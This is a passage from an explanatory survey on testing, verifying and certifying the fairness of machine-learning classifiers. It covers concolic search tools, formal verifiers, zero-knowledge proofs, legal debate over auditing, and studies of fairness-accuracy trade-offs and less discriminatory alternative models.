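A tester who finds no failures may have looked in the wrong places. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents a more systematic search. The method, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", runs an actual file through the network, then uses a solver to find another file that takes a different path. In the networks tested, each hidden neuron either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum, so a file's path is the pattern of neurons that are off or on. For all files with the same pattern, the network is a linear formula, which a solver can handle.

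The tool PyFair joins two copies of the network, which share every input except the protected attribute. A final node outputs 1 if the copies give different results. To find a pair of people the classifier treats differently, PyFair searches for one combined input that makes this node output 1.

A simpler version of the search, without the double network, found a failure in 23 of 25 networks. Four of the 23 were bank-marketing networks in which random sampling had found no failures. That sampling had used 100 rounds of 100 random records, changing the customer's age each time. By the usual rule of thumb, if n random tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is 3 in 10,000. For one of the four networks, the search needed ten hours and 590 starting files to find a failure.

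The concolic search also missed failures. It tried 1,500 starting files on one credit network and found none, although Fairify, an older tool, had found one in the same network. An operator who reports an unsuccessful search should therefore disclose the method, the running time and the number of files. Proving that no failure exists would require ruling out every pattern, and a network with 45 such neurons can have up to 35 trillion patterns.

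### Severe failures and imaginary people

At the other extreme, a search may return thousands of failures without showing which ones matter. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by severity. Its tool, HyFair, holds a person's other features fixed, varies the protected attributes, and sorts the model's scores into bands five percentage points wide. It measures how arbitrary the treatment is by k, the number of bands that contain at least one score. HyFair finds a first failure with a solver, then looks for the highest k by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

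In one census network, a four-hour search found 2,245 failures on average. Fewer than four per search were of the worst kind, with scores in 19 of the 20 bands. For these invented people, changing their protected attributes could move the model's score almost anywhere on the scale. HyFair also fits a decision tree that describes where severe failures occur. One branch for this network covers people who are not in a civilian marriage, work no more than 64 hours a week and have capital gains of no more than 11,000, with further limits on employer and native country.

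A company can object that the people found by a search don't exist. The version of the census data that Du and Chen used has 45,222 records, but its features allow 4.81 billion combinations, so a search can easily produce a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. Flipping an attribute can also create contradictions, such as a woman whose relationship status is "husband". Akash and colleagues exclude some of these cases with hand-written rules, but acknowledge that unrealistic ones may remain.

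Some tools try to make the test pairs more realistic. LIMI (2023) searches among the outputs of a generative model trained on real records. Du and Chen's add-on goes further by requiring one member of each pair to be a real record. These methods make failures more convincing, but a test that changes the protected attribute in an applicant's own file serves her better. An unrealistic failure still shows that the model uses the attribute, but it doesn't show that anyone was denied a loan because of it.

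### A model that never receives the attribute

The lender that used only postcodes would pass all of these tests. Its model has no input for group membership, so changing the group in a file can't change the decision. Even an exhaustive search would find nothing, yet this lender approves 90% of group A and 20% of group B. When a model leaves out the protected attribute, a regulator who has seen the list of inputs learns nothing more from a pass on the flip test.

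One reply is to change the attribute together with whatever it affects. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, illustrate this with a small hiring program that never receives ethnicity. It hires applicants whose college ranks 5th or better, and anyone for whom

years of experience − college rank > −5.

In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group worsens an applicant's college rank by 5 places. An applicant outside that group with 12 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores −4 on the formula, so the program hires him. If he belonged to the group, his college would rank 21st and his score would be −9, so the program would reject him. Changing only ethnicity in the test changes no decisions. Adjusting the college rank as well changes the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants.

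Their tool, Remi, then trains a decision tree to separate the pairs that fail from the pairs that pass, and turns its branches into rules. For the hiring program it produced 97 rules, which covered 98% of the failures. One rule covers 301 failures in which an applicant has 12 to 15 years of experience and their college's rank worsens from roughly 15th to 17th to between about 18th and 23rd. The applicant above is one of these. A rule like this is more useful to a regulator than a list of 301 pairs because it shows that the difference in treatment comes from college rank.

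The adjustment of 5 places is correct here because the programmers wrote it into the simulation. For a real employer, someone would have to estimate it, and the employer could dispute the estimate, as it could any causal model behind a claim of counterfactual fairness. The employer could also accept the figure and argue that college rank predicts good work, a job-relatedness defence that belongs to the second step of a disparate impact case. A failure on the plain flip test is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, since the protected attribute itself changed the decision.

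### Résumés that differ only in a name

Employers who screen applications with a language model may not give it a field for race, but résumés usually include a name, so testers can submit the same résumé under different names, as economists have long done with human employers. Because the name is part of the model's input, the model can fail this test, whereas the postcode lender could not fail the flip test.

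A single pair is weak evidence if the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose it recommends an interview for a certain résumé 70% of the time, whatever the name. Two submissions will get different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The tester therefore needs many pairs and must count how many differences favour each name. If the name had no effect, about 420 of 1,000 pairs would differ, roughly 210 each way. If 250 favoured the white-sounding name and 170 the Black-sounding one, interview rates would be 8 percentage points apart. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 10,000 such tests.

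In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan, at the University of Washington, tested language models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. Résumés with white-associated names did better by a statistically significant margin in 85% of the comparisons by race, while those with female-associated names did so in only 11% of the comparisons by gender. These percentages don't measure the size of the advantage.

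In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found the opposite pattern in models that decided whom to interview. Simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate produced little bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

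The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different kinds of model for different tasks. Vendors have since released newer models. The studies show how poorly results transfer between models and tasks. If a vendor's model passes a name test with a bare prompt, that is weak evidence about how it would behave with the prompt an employer uses. Names also suggest age and social class, so a tester should use many names for each group. Changing the name leaves other clues to race in place, such as a college or a student society, so a model that relied on those could still pass.

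### Retraining on the failures

Developers can add the failures to the training data and retrain the model. Each invented file then needs a label, but nobody knows the correct one. Developers usually choose the label by a majority vote among several classifiers, which works less well if the classifiers all learned the same bias from the same records.

Udeshi and colleagues added only some of the failures to the training data, because too many would distort it. They started with 1% to 2% of the size of the original data and roughly doubled the amount each round, until the estimated share of failing files stopped falling. This share fell by 43% on average across the six classifiers, and by 94% for the decision tree. They measured the share on new random files, so the repair extended beyond the failures used in training. However, the procedure keeps a retrained model only if its estimate improves,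 which partly guarantees a good result. They also tested only gender.

After retraining lowers a classifier's failure rate, a different search can still find failures. Huang and colleagues examined a census network in which 9.33% of sampled records failed when race, age or sex changed. Retraining the network on failures found by ADF cut this rate to 2.61%, and retraining it on failures found by two versions of EIDIG cut it to 1.00% and 1.24%. PyFair still found a failure in each of the three retrained networks.

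Retraining can also increase the number of failures. In their study of discrimination clusters, Akash and colleagues retrained 18 networks, searched them again, and found more failures than before in six. The average number found in one bank-marketing network rose from 730 to about 2,170. A developer who retrains a model in response to a complaint should therefore run a new search on the final version, preferably with another tool. Elazar and Goldberg found leaks in the same way, by training a new attacker after the encoder was final.

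Remi's rules offer an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. When a new file matches a rule for failures, the program withholds its decision and can refer the case to a person. This cut the hiring program's failures from 2,250 to 2, and Akash and colleagues report reductions of 40% to 70% for neural networks. Part of the improvement comes from leaving the difficult cases undecided. Whether those applicants get fairer treatment depends on the people who review their cases, whose decisions the test does not cover.

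## Proving that a model meets a fairness condition

A search that finds no discriminatory instances doesn't show that there are none. A verifier is a program that takes a model, a range of possible inputs and a fairness condition. It tries either to prove that no pair of inputs in the range violates the condition or to find a pair that does, called a counterexample.

### A proof for a model with two inputs

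Suppose a lender scores applicants on only two inputs, their income in thousands (x, from 0 to 90) and their group (g, either 0 or 1):

s = 0.01x + 0.04g.

It approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. The condition is that changing only g must never change the decision. Because g = 1 raises the score, a counterexample has to be someone whom the lender would refuse with g = 0 and approve with g = 1. The verifier therefore looks for an income that satisfies both

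0.01x < 0.5 and 0.01x + 0.04 ≥ 0.5.

The first requires an income below 50, and the second requires an income of at least 46. The verifier can return an income of 48, which gives scores of 0.48 and 0.52 and therefore opposite decisions.

Suppose the lender rounds every income to the nearest 10 before scoring it. No multiple of 10 is at least 46 but below 50, so no rounded income can meet both requirements. The condition therefore holds for every file the lender can enter, even though the formula still gives extra points for group membership. If the lender starts entering exact incomes, the proof no longer applies.

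A verifier can also compare people who are similar but not identical. Suppose two applicants count as similar if their incomes are within 2 of each other, and similar applicants' scores may differ by at most 0.10, regardless of group. Income can account for a difference of at most 0.01 × 2 and group for 0.04, so the largest total difference is 0.06. This proves the condition for infinitely many pairs. If the limit were 0.05, two applicants in different groups with incomes of 50 and 52 would be a counterexample. This condition is related to the Lipschitz condition but is simpler, because it uses a single cut-off for similarity instead of a full metric.

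### Neural networks and the answer "unknown"

Each network that PyFair searched is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons. A verifier can therefore split the problem into one case per pattern and solve each case like the example above. *Fairify* (2022) presents a tool that does this with a solver. The tool first divides the possible inputs into smaller regions. In each region, it removes neurons that have no effect there, which leaves fewer cases. Its developers evaluated it on 25 real-world networks.

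Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so verifiers for larger networks calculate bounds on the neurons. Suppose that, for all inputs in some region, a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 3. Its true output, which is zero when z is negative and z otherwise, is a bent line. The verifier encloses it between two straight ones:

z ≤ output ≤ 0.75 × (z + 1).

Once the verifier has done this for every neuron, it has only linear formulas to combine and can calculate a limit on the network's final output. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified but Private* that CROWN, a method of this kind, takes less than half a second per case on a network with 2.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

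The straight lines allow outputs that the neuron can't produce. When z is 0, the neuron outputs 0 but the upper line allows 0.75, and such errors can build up from layer to layer. Suppose a condition allows scores to differ by 0.10, the true maximum is 0.08, and the calculated limit is 0.14. The model meets the condition, but the verifier can't prove it and has no counterexample either, so it reports "unknown". Case splitting avoids these errors, but it can run out of time, which also leaves the answer unknown. It would be misleading for a company to present such a result as "no violation found" or for a critic to present it as "failed verification".

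Proofs also differ in how many people they cover. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes global individual fairness, which covers every possible input, from local individual fairness, which often covers only the neighbourhood of particular inputs. Most results for larger networks are local. *NNV3* (2026) reports local tests of two networks trained on census data. When only the protected attribute could change, the verifier certified 87% to 89% of the people tested, in under a second each. When other inputs could vary too, the certified share fell as the permitted variation grew. The model doesn't necessarily discriminate against the people without a certificate, because failing to prove fairness is different from finding a counterexample.

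*Correct-By-Construction* points out that verification alone does not make an unfair model fairer. Its approach builds the fairness guarantee into training.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

All these verifiers need the model's weights, which companies tend to guard as trade secrets, so outsiders have to take the company's word that the verification succeeded. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) brought this problem into the legal debate in *Accountable Algorithms*. They describe unproven claims about an algorithm as "just words on paper" and observe that organisations regularly make such claims, perhaps because the law requires a disclosure or because they want goodwill.

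Many legal scholars had called for more transparency, and the most obvious way to provide it is to publish the code. Kroll and colleagues object that this can help tax cheats avoid an audit, or expose trade secrets and personal data. It may also explain little, because the code of a machine-learning system shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned. And an applicant refused a loan still couldn't tell whether the lender had used the published rule in her case. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic tools that can be used to answer some of these questions while keeping the model secret.

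A commitment lets a lender put its model on record without revealing it. The lender runs its model file and a secret key through a public formula and publishes the resulting short code, for example in a newspaper. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the lender can't feasibly find a different model that produces the same code. If a court later orders disclosure, the lender hands over the file and the key, and anyone can repeat the calculation to see if the codes match. A match proves that the lender had fixed its model by the date of publication. The lender could still commit to a meaningless file or refuse to hand over the file and key, but a court could punish it for that and infer that the contents were unfavorable to the lender.

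A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a secret has a certain property without revealing anything else about it. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man doubts his friend's claim that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks his friend whether he swapped them. The friend can see the colours, so he is right every time. If they repeat the test 20 times, someone who was only guessing would have about a one in a million chance of getting every answer right. The man becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red.

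A lender can use the two tools together to commit to its model, an applicant's file and the decision, and then prove that the committed model produces that decision from that file. It can also prove that the model as a whole has some property. For example, a regulator could publish a program that checks whether a model uses race as an input, and the lender could prove that its secret model would pass.

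Kroll and colleagues also address decisions that involve chance. These arise in individual fairness because the Lipschitz condition may require a lender to approve an applicant with 70% probability. A dishonest lender could repeat the draw until it got the result it wanted. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose calculating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value that no interested party controls, so that a reviewer can reproduce the draw.

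### What "Accountable Algorithms" claims about fairness

The article makes stronger claims about procedural regularity than about nondiscrimination. Procedural regularity means applying the same rule to everyone and fixing that rule before knowing whom it will affect. The article calls nondiscrimination a more complicated goal and the tools for it less robust. It gives the individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues, the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, and several other fair machine learning methods as examples of properties that an operator could build into a system and certify.

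Kroll and colleagues do not recommend any particular fairness property. They write that none is enough on its own to guarantee compliance with a policy, that policymakers must decide which ones fit the goal of nondiscrimination, and that fairness should always remain open to review after the fact. They also warn that verification typically proves only that software matches its specification, which may itself be unlawful or bad policy. A company therefore can't fairly cite the article to support a claim that a certified model is lawful.

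In one passage, the article goes too far by claiming that classifiers with access only to the prototypes "must necessarily not discriminate", because they can't identify which group a prototype represents. Later work on fair representations found that this guarantee can fail when different people apply or when the user adds other data.

The article also argues that building in nondiscrimination from the start would be the safest course legally, because *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's firefighters, suggests that organisations may be barred from correcting a discriminatory algorithm once they have used it.

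### Kim's reply

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the law professor Pauline Kim (2017) replied that the causes of bias often lie outside the code. A hiring model may learn from the ratings of prejudiced supervisors. It may reward physical strength in a job where dexterity matters more. Or sexual harassment may make women less productive in some workplaces, and the model will accurately record their lower productivity.

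She objects to the similarity condition because someone has to measure the relevant features. Everyone might agree that leadership matters for a job, but if biased people score it, a model can treat equal scores equally and still discriminate. The article also suggests hiring some randomly chosen candidates whom the model rates poorly and seeing how they do. She says this can expose a wrong prediction, but it doesn't help if the same biased supervisors judge the new recruits. Employers would also have to hide from those supervisors which recruits had been chosen at random.

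Kim concludes that organisations must audit actual outcomes by race and sex, and that the law allows them to act on what they find. In her reading, *Ricci* concerned identifiable people who had prepared for an exam on announced terms and then lost the benefit of their results. Applicants have no comparable claim to an unchanging algorithm, so an employer can revise it for future decisions. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a white officer's claim after the city replaced a promotion exam. It held that adopting the new exam was not a race-based adverse action, even if the city partly wanted more racially balanced results.

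A proof that a model meets a fairness condition may not address the complaint against it. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, supervisors rate women's leadership one point lower than that of equally good men. A model that never receives the candidate's sex selects everyone with a rating of at least 7. A verifier can prove that candidates with equal ratings always get the same decision. But a woman who deserves a 7 gets a 6, and the model rejects her. No proof about the model can reveal the error, because it is in the rating. An audit of selection rates could show a gap between men and women, although someone would still have to trace it to the supervisors.

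An outcome audit has a different weakness because the company can change the model the next day. A commitment to the audited model, with a proof for each later decision, would expose the change. The technical tools can therefore make the audits Kim wants harder to evade. Kim has the stronger argument on discrimination itself, and Kroll and colleagues accept much of it when they insist on later review. She also has the better reading of *Ricci*, at least for changes that affect only future applicants. According to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), Kim has more recently argued that anti-discrimination law needs to be combined with broader systems for regulating algorithms.

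### Fairness proofs in practice

Computer scientists have since built systems that produce such proofs. *FairProof* (2024) gives each person a certificate of how fair the model is for files similar to their own. *OATH* (2024) has the company prove that it answered a sample of its customers' queries correctly, and uses those answers to check group fairness. *FairZK* (2025), by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, calculates a group fairness score from the model's weights, without running the model on any data. PANDA, built by Zhong and colleagues, proves that a model gives the same result for every input close to a particular case.

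| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | One person's file and similar files | 130 parameters | Several minutes |
| *OATH* | Group rates among answered queries | 62,000 parameters | About four days, as estimated by Zhang and colleagues |
| *FairZK* | A limit on the gap between groups | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | Inputs close to one case | 2.9 million parameters | Four to six minutes |

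The OATH figure comes from a competing team, and *OATH* itself reports scaling to networks with tens of millions of parameters. Because its audit samples answers at random, it can check roughly the same number however many the company has given. If one answer in a thousand were fake, a random check of 7,600 answers would have a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one fake, whether the company had given a million answers or a hundred million.

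The speed of FairZK is impressive, but its scores are hard to use. For logistic regression, the score is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average predictions:

gap ≤ 0.25 × |w₁δ₁ + … + wₖδₖ| + 0.5 × (|w₁|Δ₁ + … + |wₖ|Δₖ).

Each w is a weight, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages on that input, and Δ is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. With one input, a weight of 2, a δ of 0.1 and a Δ of 0.5, the limit is 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which allows for the most extreme applicants.

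The limit becomes far looser with more inputs and layers. A gap can never be larger than 1, yet all 18 scores that Zhang and colleagues report are above 1. In one census model, the measured gap between men and women was 0.192 and the score was 10.32. A neural network trained on the same data had a gap of 0.007 but a score of 54.79. The proof establishes that the company calculated its score correctly, but a score above 1 doesn't rule out a gap of any size. Zhang and colleagues call tighter limits an open problem. They suggest comparing a model's score with those of public models of the same design, since fairer models had lower scores within each design they tested.

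The largest networks PANDA was tested on recognised handwritten digits. Its only fairness benchmark was a census network with ten hidden neurons, for which a proof took 35 seconds to produce and about one second to check. For the large networks, keeping the model private made the work hundreds of times slower than running CROWN openly. Each case took nearly four minutes, so certifying 1,500 applicants on a network of that size would take one processor core about four days. Zhong and colleagues measured these times on a simpler version that doesn't fully hide the model, and they estimate that full secrecy would make producing a proof slower by a small constant factor. The proofs apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers, and, like CROWN, PANDA can't settle every case.

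A customer also needs to know that the company used the certified model in her case, and showing this requires a separate proof for each decision. One system can produce such proofs for a language model with 13 billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues report that it needs about 15 minutes per answer on graphics processors. That delay might be acceptable for a mortgage decision, but hardly for an initial screening of thousands of résumés.

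*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) compares nine cryptographic schemes for certifying models. Four certify accuracy, three group fairness, one individual fairness and one a form of privacy. Only two, FairProof and OATH, keep checking after the model is in use. Under at least some conditions, six of the nine can certify a model that passes the audit but behaves differently with new people.

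Zhang and colleagues use aggregate statistics, such as those published by a census bureau, instead of a single test dataset, so their limit holds for any population that fits the statistics. But a particular lender's applicants may be younger, poorer or more alike than the country as a whole. If no suitable public figures exist, the system can prove that someone calculated the statistics correctly from a private dataset, but not that the people in that dataset resemble the lender's applicants.

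## Experiments on what fairness costs in accuracy

A lender whose model fails a fairness test often replies that a fairer model would make worse predictions. If this is true, it can be a defence to a disparate impact claim, because the fairer model would not serve the lender's purpose as well. Researchers test this claim by training models with and without a fairness method, then comparing their accuracy and the gaps between groups.

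### How researchers compare methods

Fairness methods can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving more weight to people in group B who repaid. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a penalty for the gap between groups. Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its decisions, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. A company that buys its model from a vendor may only be able to use post-processing.

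Researchers train each model on one part of the data and measure it on a held-out test set, because a model can do well on its training records by memorising them. Most methods have a setting for how strongly to enforce fairness. Suppose method X is 82% accurate with a gap of 10 percentage points between groups, and method Y is 80% accurate with a gap of 4. These two results don't show which method is better. But if a stricter setting gives X an accuracy of 81% with a gap of 4, X is better than Y at that gap.

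Researchers therefore run each method at many settings and plot accuracy against disparity. The best results form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which any further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy. The curve can also show a regulator which reductions lower accuracy most. For example, removing the first six points of disparity might lower accuracy by one point, while removing the last four might lower it by another five. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024), which covers seven methods and seven datasets, warns that comparisons can still miss trends if researchers use only one training configuration or pool results from different datasets.

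### What the large comparisons found

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used program for setting group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, lending, health care, education and other fields, with two or three models in each. The program reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5.

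The five failures in the first set all reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on, so they were due more to careless measurement than to the method. It is plausible that adjustment harms models that are already nearly fair, since much of a small measured gap may be noise, but four cases are too few to establish this. Narla also found that the program gave different results in identical runs, because it decides some cases by a random draw. A company that uses it therefore needs to record the starting value for those draws, as Kroll and colleagues propose.

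Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, in *Bias Begins with Data*. They paired 44 datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits of each case, producing 5,440 models. No method was consistently best. The methods often changed fairness or accuracy scores by 0.01 or less, and where fairness improved, accuracy often fell. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues tended to rank well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

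Language models have not displaced the older methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional methods with eight that give a language model a written description of each person, usually with a few labelled examples. On six tasks, the conventional methods were on average 11% more accurate and did 48% to 60% better on measures of fairness. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, but stronger models gave the same result.

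Li and colleagues found that previous studies reporting good results for the language-model methods had used artificial test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. Balancing the test set improved the fairness scores by 36% to 138%. A regulator should therefore ask whether a vendor's test set has the same mix of people as the applicants the model will be used on.

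As Narla recounts, Friedler and colleagues had already found in 2019 that fairness methods were sensitive to how the data were split into training and test sets. This is to be expected when test sets are small. With 200 people from each group and selection rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' rates is about 10 percentage points either way, so two equally good methods can easily swap ranks from one split to the next. In 2023 Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods, but on only five datasets, all supplied with one software toolkit.

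Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked whether the many methods published since 2016 were better at equalising error rates than simple group-specific thresholds. They argued that earlier comparisons were biased against thresholds. Researchers had required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave a gap, and had sometimes started the other methods from a better underlying model.

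Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by setting thresholds that allowed the same gap between groups as the competing methods did. For the second, they reset the thresholds of every model, including those trained with fairness methods, for accuracy alone. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good a model's underlying scores are. They then picked the model with the best scores on each dataset and adjusted its thresholds to reach different levels of disparity. They trained 11,000 models, using six datasets and 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Within the margin of error, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity.

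This is strong evidence for tabular data, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Simson and colleagues found no single best method, but they applied thresholds only to logistic regression, not to the most accurate model available. Because group-specific thresholds may count as disparate treatment, an American lender may have to choose a legally safer method that loses more accuracy.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

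Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied problems in which a public body must allocate limited resources. They found that increasing fairness reduced accuracy by a negligible amount across policy areas, resource levels, time periods and relative group sizes. This seems to contradict the theorem that a classifier with equal selection rates must make a minimum number of errors when base rates differ.

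Both can be true, because the theorem constrains only models that are already very accurate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a model must be before the limit matters. They measure a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of false positives. A rule with equal selection rates and no loss of utility exists if the current model's utility is no higher than

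U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay. For the lender with 1,500 applicants, with λ set at 1, the smaller of 1,000/800 and 500/700 is 0.71, so U* is 1 − 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.86. The lender's utility is only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so its gap is not mathematically unavoidable.

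That doesn't mean it can build the better model, because the formula covers every possible way of choosing applicants, including ways that require knowing who will repay. But better data may help. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that other researchers have improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

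The kind of decision being made may also help to explain Rodolfa and colleagues' findings. Suppose an agency has 100 places on a support programme and gives them to the people with the highest predicted need. To balance the groups, it replaces five people who each have a 60% chance of needing help with five who each have a 58% chance. On average, the programme then reaches 0.1 fewer people in need. A small correction near the cut-off therefore reduces accuracy very little, although a large one would reduce it more.

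The theorem also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If 40 people in group B defaulted only because of unfair loan terms, a model that predicts they would repay on normal terms may be right, but a test against the old records counts 40 mistakes. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports a simulation of this problem. As models were made fairer, their predictions got worse on test data that contained the bias but better on data from a simulated world without it. The researchers could make this comparison because they had built both worlds. A complainant who argues that a lender's accuracy figures are biased needs evidence of how the records came to be wrong.

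### Many models with the same accuracy

If a developer retrains a model with a different random seed or a slightly different sample, the new model may be equally accurate but make its mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The lender's current classifier makes 300 mistakes. Another might also make 300, but wrongly refuse 20 more people in group A and 20 fewer in group B. Selection rates would then be 54% and 48% instead of 56% and 44%, which halves the gap. The lender would still make 640 good loans and 140 bad ones.

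*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that less discriminatory alternatives exist "in nearly all cases" where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and argues that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find them. Multiplicity also means that a person's result may depend on which of the equally good models the company happened to choose. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives a way to calculate the probability that a person's prediction would flip under a different one.

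A search for an alternative is therefore a fairness test in its own right. Laufer and colleagues tried a simple version:

1. Divide the data into training, evaluation and test sets.
2. Train 100 models, each on a different random sample of the training set.
3. Choose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on the evaluation set.
4. Measure that model on the test set, which played no part in the choice.

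The experiments used Adult, a dataset of US census records on income, and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 old loan records. Each change below is the difference between the chosen model and the average of the 100 models.

| Data and model | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | Chosen model also had the smallest gap on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% of searches |
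| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.001 | 1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.006 | 2% |
| German Credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.003 | 1% |

The search reduced the gap for all three models on Adult, and the random forest's predictions improved too. None of the reductions on German Credit was statistically significant, and the search found the fairest model about as often as picking one of 100 at random would. That dataset is small, and the gap was tiny to begin with. Even on Adult, searches with random forests usually passed over a model that turned out to be fairer on the test set. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a company just because it rejected such a model, since a company searching in good faith will often reject one.

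A company also has to decide when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for this. After t models, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than the best so far is at most

p = 1 − (20 × (t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

After 101 models, p is 7.3%. If the smallest gap so far is 8 points, another model can't reduce it by more than 8, so the expected gain from training one more is at most 0.073 × 8, or about 0.6 points. After 1,001 models, the expected gain is below 0.1 points. The company stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost of another model. With limited test data, the rule also needs an assumption about how far measured gaps differ from true ones.

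Hays and colleagues tried the rule on income, employment and mortgage data, training about 4 million models. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 points between the fairest and least fair models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one added a gain of only hundredths of a percent. The models cost about $0.00004 each to train, so a company with models this small could hardly argue that training more of them is too expensive. But they trained each model on at most 3,000 people, and they expect less variation and higher costs with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

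The rule shows only that more retraining of the same kind is unlikely to help. Different inputs, such as rent payments, or a different type of model might still produce a better alternative.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replace random retraining with an exhaustive search. Their program looks for the linear model with the smallest disparity among those whose false positive and false negative rates are both no higher than the current model's. Limiting only the total number of mistakes would not protect the lender's profits. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, a model that approves 30 more people who repay and 30 more who default makes as many mistakes as before but earns the lender less.

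If the program finds no alternative, this proves that no linear model within those limits is less discriminatory on the population examined. That is a much better defence than an unsuccessful random search, but it doesn't cover other kinds of model.

A rule found by searching existing data may not work as well on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues point out that anyone who already has the data can almost always construct a rule that looks better on that data. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people in the old records who repaid, and everybody in the new records. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap between groups on the new ones, but it would be useless for lending. They argue that a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, and should be wary of a complex model offered in place of a simple one.

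Suppose two models looked equally fair when the lender chose between them, but a year of real decisions shows that the model it rejected would have had a smaller fairness gap. The lender then has a good reason to switch, though the later data is poor evidence that its choice was wrong at the time.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test that assumes a less discriminatory alternative does not exist and rejects that assumption if the data contradict it strongly enough. With few records, such a test can easily miss an alternative, so failing to reject that assumption doesn't prove that none exists.

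For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors connected with US lending. All the interviewees at regulated lenders said their employer had a team responsible for fair lending, and nearly all believed that they had to test their models for discrimination. But lenders varied widely in how they tested and how they searched for alternatives. A lender that reports finding no alternative should also disclose how it searched, as should anyone who reports finding no discriminatory instances.

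### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Levelling down means closing it without any benefit to the worse-off group. Suppose a medical test finds 90 of 100 sick patients in group A and 75 of 100 in group B. Three changes would each cut the gap from 15 points to 5:

| | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | Total found |
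|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90 | 75 | 15 | 165 |
| Levelling down | 80 | 75 | 5 | 155 |
| Gains for B at A's expense | 86 | 81 | 5 | 167 |
| Levelling up | 90 | 85 | 5 | 175 |

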